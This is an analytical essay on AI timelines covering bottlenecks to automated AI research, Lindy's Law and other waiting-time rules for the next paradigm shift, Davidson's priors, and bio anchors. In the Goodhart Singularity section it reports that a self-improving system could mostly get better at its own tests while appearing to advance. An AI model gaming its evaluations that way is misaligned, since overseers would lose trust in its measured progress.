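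AIs that do research still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not go directly into products. The AI researchers also have to run on chips, which leaves fewer for their experiments. If every idea needed a fixed amount of experimental compute, a million extra AI researchers would only add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

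Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour could replace experimental compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Labour seemed able to replace compute if experiments can stay the same size, but the two seemed to work only in combination if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs could give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

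One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to test a model of a given size and ability, and Barnett's figures suggest that about half of published pretraining innovations needed no more compute than GPT-2's training run. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experimental compute would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

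These replies work less well for methods whose benefits grow with scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is optimistic about automated research, but accepts that efficiency might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would cut r in half. If r had been 2, research would keep a steady pace instead of accelerating. If r had been 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Forethought says this could "very plausibly" block an explosion driven by software alone. This is the most serious of the bottlenecks, given the earlier evidence that the Transformer and Chinchilla produced most of the measured efficiency gain.

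In practice, compute would grow too, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This second feedback loop would run much more slowly than one inside a data centre, because chip factories take years to build.

### Data

Past progress also relied on more and better training data. Forethought doubts that the quantity of data would limit automated research, since a more efficient method needs less data by definition, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment. It is more concerned about data quality. So far, companies have improved quality by filtering the web, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into training tasks. These methods all draw on skills that people already have, so once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any it learned from.

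Forethought replies that AI can already do this to some extent. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things its trainers can't. A model can also think for a long time to produce a good demonstration, and its successor can learn to do the same faster.

A second problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", applies more directly to new methods. Current models learned about Transformers from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. A person might learn the new method from one paper, but a model that needs many examples could become worse at research under the paradigm it had just invented. The model could write the missing material itself, but this would take compute and might train the next model less well than human writing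 would.

Forethought expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It reasons that they make every step harder by about the same amount. At r = 2, if each doubling took 50% longer, ten doublings would take 30 months instead of 20, and each would still be quicker than the one before. But if good data became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability, the difficulty would grow with each step and r would fall.

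### Refining the current paradigm or finding the next one

If LLMs can't reach AGI, AI researchers would bring it closer only by finding another method.

Current evidence is stronger for refinement. AI helps most where answers are easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in running models efficiently than in designing new architectures. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in developers' own tests, models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. These results are only rough evidence, because test questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real LLM.

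AI's research judgment seems to be improving, though. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model chose a better next step in research sessions than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than seeing that the whole field should try something else. People are still better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end, according to the same summary.

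AI could partly make up for weak judgment by trying more ideas. Forethought suggests that if deep learning turned out to be the obstacle, companies could have AI run a massive parallel search for alternatives. The Transformer's published experiments would take about 17 minutes on a hundred H100s, so a lab with ten thousand H100s could run ten thousand sets of experiments of that size in a little over a day. The lab would miss methods that look modest in small tests unless it also measured how their advantage changed with compute, which would take more and larger runs.

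Such a search also needs a target that a program can score. Sample efficiency is a fairly good target, because a lab can count how many examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar game. A new paradigm that improved research taste or the ability to run a company would be much harder to recognise. If choosing directions and judging results took half the research time and people still had to do it, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to twofold, however fast AI ran the experiments. A forecaster who thinks LLMs fall short of AGI should therefore apply only part of METR's 1.9x to the search for their successor.

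### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

Even if AI fully automated AI research, the resulting AI might not be good at much else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For closing an investment round or negotiating with a militia, the web has plenty of commentary but hardly any record of the steps people took, so a model that learned more from each example would still lack examples to learn from. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

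He also doubts that AI could simulate what is missing. AI researchers sealed in a data centre would have to judge their progress by tests, which measure real ability imperfectly. In one case he cites, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the code changes that an automatic grader accepted. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it, so the system could appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at its own tests. Some information, such as what customers will buy, also doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell them something.

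Forethought responds that the automated researchers would need to discover a learning algorithm, not the skills themselves. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both. The Transformer was designed for text and also works on images and sound. The human learning algorithm evolved long before anyone did abstract mathematics, but people can still learn it. AI companies could develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software or playing an online game, before trying it on real jobs.

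Reed anticipated part of this, asking how AI researchers could tell which continual-learning algorithm was best without testing them on a varied set of real problems. The examples of AlphaZero and Transformers don't fully resolve this question, because AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear winner in every game, and Transformers still needed large amounts of images and sound. But labs do have some access to real problems, since customers already use their models for many kinds of work, and a method that worked across very different digital tasks would probably carry over to others to some degree.

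Both sides expect AI to need real-world data eventually, and disagree mostly about how long collecting it would take. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion, though companies might refuse to share their data and employees might resist. Reed expects that putting AI to work in one industry after another will be slow and expensive.

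*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this outcome by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, since the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Reed's objection therefore hardly affects the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it could add years to 80,000 Hours' forecast of a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

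## Estimating when the next shift will come and putting it into a forecast

Forecasters who think LLMs will fall short of AGI have to estimate the date of a discovery that nobody has made yet. They can't extrapolate that date from a trend, so they usually rely on how long earlier shifts took to arrive.

### Alexander's waiting-time rule

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates the wait from one number, the time since the last comparable shift. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last shift came a years ago, then

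chance of no shift in the next t years = a ÷ (a + t)

The Transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote in 2026. The formula gives a 50% chance that the next shift of that size is more than nine years away, and a 25% chance that it comes within three. For a shift as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that the shift comes within a little over five.

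Alexander is arguing with people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He replies that even they should give a 25% chance that the paradigm will arrive in the next three to five years, about when believers in LLMs expect AGI. The arithmetic is right, but anyone who relies on the formula for that 25% also has to accept the 10% chance it gives that nothing as big as the Transformer will appear for 81 years.

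*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the intuition with geysers. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, but likely (86%, by the formula) if the sign says ten minutes ago. Alexander also applies the rule to the AI scaling trend, which he dates from 2019, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Dating the trend from 2017, which he also considers, would make that 18%.

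### When the rule works

The geyser argument assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment between eruptions. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same premise to predict how long Broadway plays would run. Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that 44 plays were running when Gott published, and that the 42 that had closed by 2016 all did so within his 95% range.

That record is less impressive than it sounds because the predicted range is very wide. Gott's method gives a 95% chance that the remaining wait is between 1/39 of the elapsed time and 39 times it. For the Transformer, the range for the next comparable shift is three months to 351 years from now.

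Ord makes a related point about human lives. Suppose someone predicted, in every year of every person's life, that the person would live to twice their current age. Half the predictions would be too high and half too low, so the method would be perfectly calibrated. But it would also mean predicting that ten-year-olds will die at 20 and eighty-year-olds will reach 160. Lindy's Law gives a good estimate when only the elapsed time is known, but it gets worse relative to other methods as more information comes in.

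People probably don't ask about the next AI paradigm at random moments either. They ask when AI is in the news, which tends to be soon after a shift has produced results. If most such questions come early in the gap between shifts, the true waits are longer than the rule suggests. But some people ask because they think the current method is nearing its limits, and if they are usually right, the true waits are shorter. It isn't clear which effect is bigger.

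The rule has a second justification that does not need a random moment. Suppose shifts arrive at a constant yearly rate k, but nobody knows what k is, and every value between zero and some maximum K seems equally likely. For a known k, the chance of going t years without a shift is e^(−kt). Averaging over the possible values of k gives

(1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt)

which is close to 1 ÷ (Kt) once t is long enough. To find the chance of another t years without a shift after a years without one, divide the value at a + t by the value at a. The result is a ÷ (a + t), the formula Alexander uses.

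On this account, the expected wait grows because each year without a shift is evidence that the rate of shifts is low, even though finding one has not become any harder. The long tail comes from the possibility that the rate is very close to zero, and Ord shows that if the rate is certain to exceed some minimum, the tail eventually falls off exponentially. With so many people now working on AI, it seems reasonable to rule out the very lowest rates, in which case the 10% chance of an 81-year wait is too high.

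The rate might also change. Alexander asks whether the next paradigm will be harder to find because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. He answers that fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has added them unusually fast, so he treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait. If the yearly chance of a shift rises in proportion to the time since the last one, as in one of Ord's variants, the formula becomes (a ÷ (a + t))², and the median wait after the Transformer falls from nine years to 3.7. However, "upper bound" is too strong, because most of the new researchers work on LLMs and it is doubtful that the search for alternatives has grown as fast as the field.

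### A constant arrival rate

The obvious alternative is to count past shifts and divide by the years they took. If shifts arrive independently at a yearly rate r, then

chance of at least one shift in t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

Alexander's list of landmarks has six entries in about 76 years, starting with neural networks around 1950. That rate of one every 12.7 years gives a 33% chance of another within five years. (Strictly, the first entry shouldn't count because it marks the start of the period, and excluding it lowers the chance to 28%.) But three of the six came in the 16 years after deep learning: the Transformer in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024. At that rate, the five-year chance is 61%.

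The median wait is 8.8 years at the slower rate and 3.7 years at the faster one. Because these rates are constant, neither median grows as time passes without a shift. If no shift has come by 2029, the median under Alexander's rule will have risen from nine years to twelve.

The two approaches are closer than they look. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula for events whose rate is unknown:

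chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t ÷ T)^(−S)

T is the time since the earliest event on the list, and S is the number of events, including that one. With a single event, the formula is exactly Alexander's rule. It gives a 32% chance of a shift within five years using the six entries since 1950, and 66% using the four since 2010. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the formula leans towards early arrival because it adds one imaginary event to the record. Without that event, the figures would be 27% and 56%. Starting the list in 2010 instead of 1950 therefore roughly doubles the probability, while allowing for uncertainty in the rate changes it by a few points.

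Whether a forecaster should prefer the recent rate of shifts depends on whether the rate has risen. It probably has, though by less than Alexander's list suggests. If shifts had arrived at a constant rate since 1950, the chance that at least four of the five after the first would fall in the last 16 years would be under 1%. But people remember recent steps in detail and compress older ones. The list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation became popular in 1986 and the LSTM appeared in 1997. Adding those two raises the chance to about 4%. Choosing the 16-year window after seeing the dates also makes the cluster look more surprising than it is.

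### The choice of what to count

The table below uses the same history throughout and changes only which shifts count and which rule applies.

| Shifts counted | Rule | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only, dated to 2010 | Alexander's | 24% |
| All six landmarks since about 1950 | Constant rate | 33% |
| The Transformer only | Alexander's | 36% |
| The Transformer and reasoning models, in the 14 years since AlexNet | Constant rate | 51% |
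| The three landmarks since 2010 | Constant rate | 61% |
| Reasoning models only, about two years old | Alexander's | 71% |

The fourth row uses the earlier judgments about which changes were paradigm shifts. It is no more objective than the other rows, because a stricter definition could exclude reasoning models and a looser one could include Chinchilla.

Alexander could object to the last row because he is asking about a shift as revolutionary as the Transformer, and few people would put reasoning models in that class. That objection is fair, but it means forecasters have to rank shifts by size before they can apply the rule. Larger shifts are rarer, so the estimate mostly reflects how big a shift the forecaster thinks AGI requires.

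AGI might also need more than one. If it needs two in sequence, the chance of getting both within t years is

1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

At the faster rate, the chance of at least two discoveries within five years is 24%, compared with 61% for at least one. Someone who thinks AGI needs both continual learning and much better sample efficiency, and that each will take a separate discovery, should use about 24%. If one discovery would supply both, the 61% figure applies.

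### Counting effort instead of years

Years are a poor measure of research effort, because a year in which ten thousand people look for something involves far more work than a year in which ten do. Tom Davidson addressed this in a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He was forecasting AGI rather than the next shift, but his method works for either.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success if all n attempts so far have failed. If each of the 64 years up to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

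Davidson thinks this is too high because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism of using the rule for any unprecedented event. Davidson replaces the 50% with a figure based on other ambitious technologies, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 a year. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses a little outside knowledge but nothing about how AI works.

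If the chance on the first attempt is 1 ÷ X, his favoured version puts the chance after n failures at

1 ÷ (X + n)

With X at 300, the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, and 64 years without success lower it only to 1 in 364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4%. This calculation is nearly the same as applying Alexander's rule to a field that has already been failing for about 364 years. It also shows why Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against AGI soon, since someone who expected the task to take centuries learns little from six decades of failure.

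Davidson then redefines an attempt, from a year to a fixed percentage increase in either the total researcher-years spent on AI or the compute used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so he expected the years to 2036 to contain unusually many attempts.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
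| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave each of the three definitions 30% of the initial weight and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He said he set these weights by intuition. His combined estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He deliberately used a method that leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do, so these numbers are not a current forecast.

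Suppose the number of people looking for a new paradigm had doubled every two years since the Transformer, like the number of machine-learning papers. If every researcher-year had the same unknown chance of success, Alexander's rule would apply to total effort instead of time. The next five years would then contain almost five times as much effort as the past nine, and the chance of a shift within them would be 83% instead of 36%. If instead each doubling of total effort had the same chance of success, because ideas get harder to find, steady growth would give a roughly constant chance per year, and counting effort instead of years would barely move the forecast earlier. Alexander's remark about researchers offsetting difficulty amounts to this second assumption. Evidence that improvements take more and more effort supports it over the first, though that evidence comes mostly from incremental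 progress, not rare breakthroughs.

### How forecasting models treat shifts

Most quantitative models of AI timelines have no explicit term for a new paradigm. Forecasters usually account for the possibility through a trend or a wide margin of error, or mention it in a caveat.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was the best-known forecast of its time. It estimated when developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020's methods. Epoch AI explains that the framework treats compute as the key bottleneck, so the date depends on how soon developers can afford enough of it. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050.

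In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander quotes Ajeya Cotra on algorithmic progress. She distinguished steady, incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would take training a transformative model from practically impossible to broadly feasible. In this report's terms, such a breakthrough removes a limit. She based her estimate of incremental progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. She assumed somewhat slower progress for a harder task, and warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

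That input caused most of the error. The model assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later measured 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the model's 3.6x. Astral Codex Ten puts the model's gap to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take almost 22 years to close at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. Cotra's forecast date was therefore too late, even though no one had found a replacement for deep learning. But much of that 200% may come from the Transformer's growing advantage at scale, as the reconstruction of efficiency gains suggested, in which case she underestimated a shift that had already happened.

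Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that a new paradigm would make such calculations irrelevant. He expected AGI before the 2050s either way, because if deep learning would take until then, researchers would find something better first. Alexander judges that the reasoning was sound but that no such shift has come, and he treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as only a kink in one trend. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, however, lists the same event among six landmarks. Both descriptions are defensible, but if Alexander's is right, reasoning models shouldn't count towards the 61% rate.

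*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method stands. It argues that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky had already warned that a breakthrough in algorithm design, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring transformative AI much sooner for reasons the model essentially left out. He added that it could come much later, for instance if some tasks could not be learned by trial and error.

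The AI Futures Project's model replaces the brain comparisons with METR's time horizons. It accounts for slower growth in chips and staff, faster research from AI assistance, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. It does not include a new paradigm as an event. When the group released the model in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether to add one, as a yearly percentage chance that the trend's slope changes.

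Suppose shifts arrive at the faster rate, and the first one makes progress 1.85 times as fast from then on, like the change on the Epoch Capabilities Index after April 2024. The average wait in the first section's worked example then falls from 5.1 years to about 4.3. The reduction is only about ten months because the shift usually comes partway through the wait, and 39% of the time it doesn't come before the milestone. Even ten months may be too much, since the measured trend already includes the effects of earlier shifts.

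In the existing model, the shape of the trend partly accounts for a future shift. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing an accelerating curve with a plain exponential moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. A doubling time of about four months, as in recent years, brought it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling gets could alone move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative uses 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter, but it still assumes a smooth trend.

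Kokotajlo also suspects that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate most AI research without human-level continual learning or data efficiency, and that paradigm shifts would follow soon after, which reverses the usual order. If he is right, past waiting times between shifts are the wrong guide, because the timing of the next one would depend on when AI takes over research from humans. In December 2025, his colleague Eli Lifland allowed for unknown problems by widening the distribution, setting his 90th percentile at 2085 instead of the model's 2062. This is sensible, but a reader can't tell how much of the extra time accounts for a missing paradigm.

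Of the forecasting approaches, plain trend extension depends least on AI methods. One example in the AI Futures Project's post starts with about $20 billion of yearly revenue at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1x a year, and reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works, and it assumes that if one method runs out, another will take over without a pause. The group is more cautious about METR's trend, to which it applies Lindy's Law, and would not confidently extend that trend for thirty years.

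### Wentworth's forecast of 2022

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth thought deep learning was about one "transformer-level" shift away from human-level AGI. The Transformer had come roughly five years after the deep-learning wave began, and another five years had passed since then, so a simple extrapolation suggested that the next shift was due. On that basis, he gave AGI a roughly 20–30% chance of arriving within about five years. He said he would lengthen his timeline considerably if another year or two passed without a shift.

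By Alexander's rule, the chance in 2022 of a comparable shift within two years was 29%. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, near the end of that period. If reasoning models were the shift Wentworth meant, his timing was good, and AGI should follow after developers have spent a few years exploiting them. If they weren't, his forecast should have lengthened considerably, since the same rule now gives only an 18% chance of such a shift in the next two years.

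Wentworth offered a partial test for what counts as a shift. He excluded the image generators of 2022 because they didn't open new classes of applications, as the Transformer had. Reasoning models did make programs that work alone for hours much more practical, but ordinary LLMs could already do some of that work. Reasonable people could therefore score his forecast as right or wrong, and any forecast that depends on "the next shift" has the same problem. Naming an observable result in advance would help.

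### A combined forecast

To put a shift into a forecast, a forecaster needs the chance that current methods suffice, the chance of AGI by a given date if they do, and the chance that the missing method arrives early enough if they don't:

chance of AGI = p × q + (1 − p) × s

Here p is the chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI, q is the chance that they reach it in time if they are enough, and s is the chance that a shift comes early enough to allow for the lag. The inputs below are illustrative. If p is 50% and q is 50% over the next five years, the first term is 25%. If a new method needs two years to take effect, the shift has to come within three years.

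| If current methods fall short | Chance the shift comes in time | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster constant rate, two-year lag | 43% | 46.5% |
| Alexander's rule, two-year lag | 25% | 37.5% |
| Two shifts needed at the faster rate, two-year lag | 11% | 30.5% |
| Five-year lag, any rate | 0% | 25% |

Whether LLMs are enough matters much less in some rows than in others. If the forecaster becomes 90% sure that they aren't, the chance of AGI in the first row falls only from 46.5% to 44%, because a new method would arrive almost as soon. The chance falls from 37.5% to 27.5% under Alexander's rule, and from 25% to 5% with a five-year lag. Two people can therefore disagree completely about LLMs and still give similar forecasts if both expect frequent shifts and a short lag.

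The lag matters less over a longer period. If current methods have a 75% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, assuming they suffice, a two-year lag gives a total probability of 76% at the faster rate and 61% by Alexander's rule. A five-year lag lowers those to 68% and 55%, drops of 8 and 6 points, compared with drops of 12.5 to 21.5 points over five years.

The formula leaves out cases where a new method reaches AGI first but LLMs would eventually have reached it too. If the two routes were independent, including these cases would raise the first row to 57% and the second to 44%. The true increase is probably smaller, because labs may not look hard for a replacement while LLMs keep improving.

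A bigger problem is that the rates are for shifts in general, and the next shift may not be the one AGI needs. If current methods fall short, none of the three landmarks since 2010 was enough, and it is generous to assume the fourth will be. If only one shift in three removes the barrier, the chance of a sufficient one within three years at the faster rate drops from 43% to 17%, and the total drops from 46.5% to 33.5%. That total is lower than the figure from Alexander's rule, even though it starts from a much higher rate of discovery.
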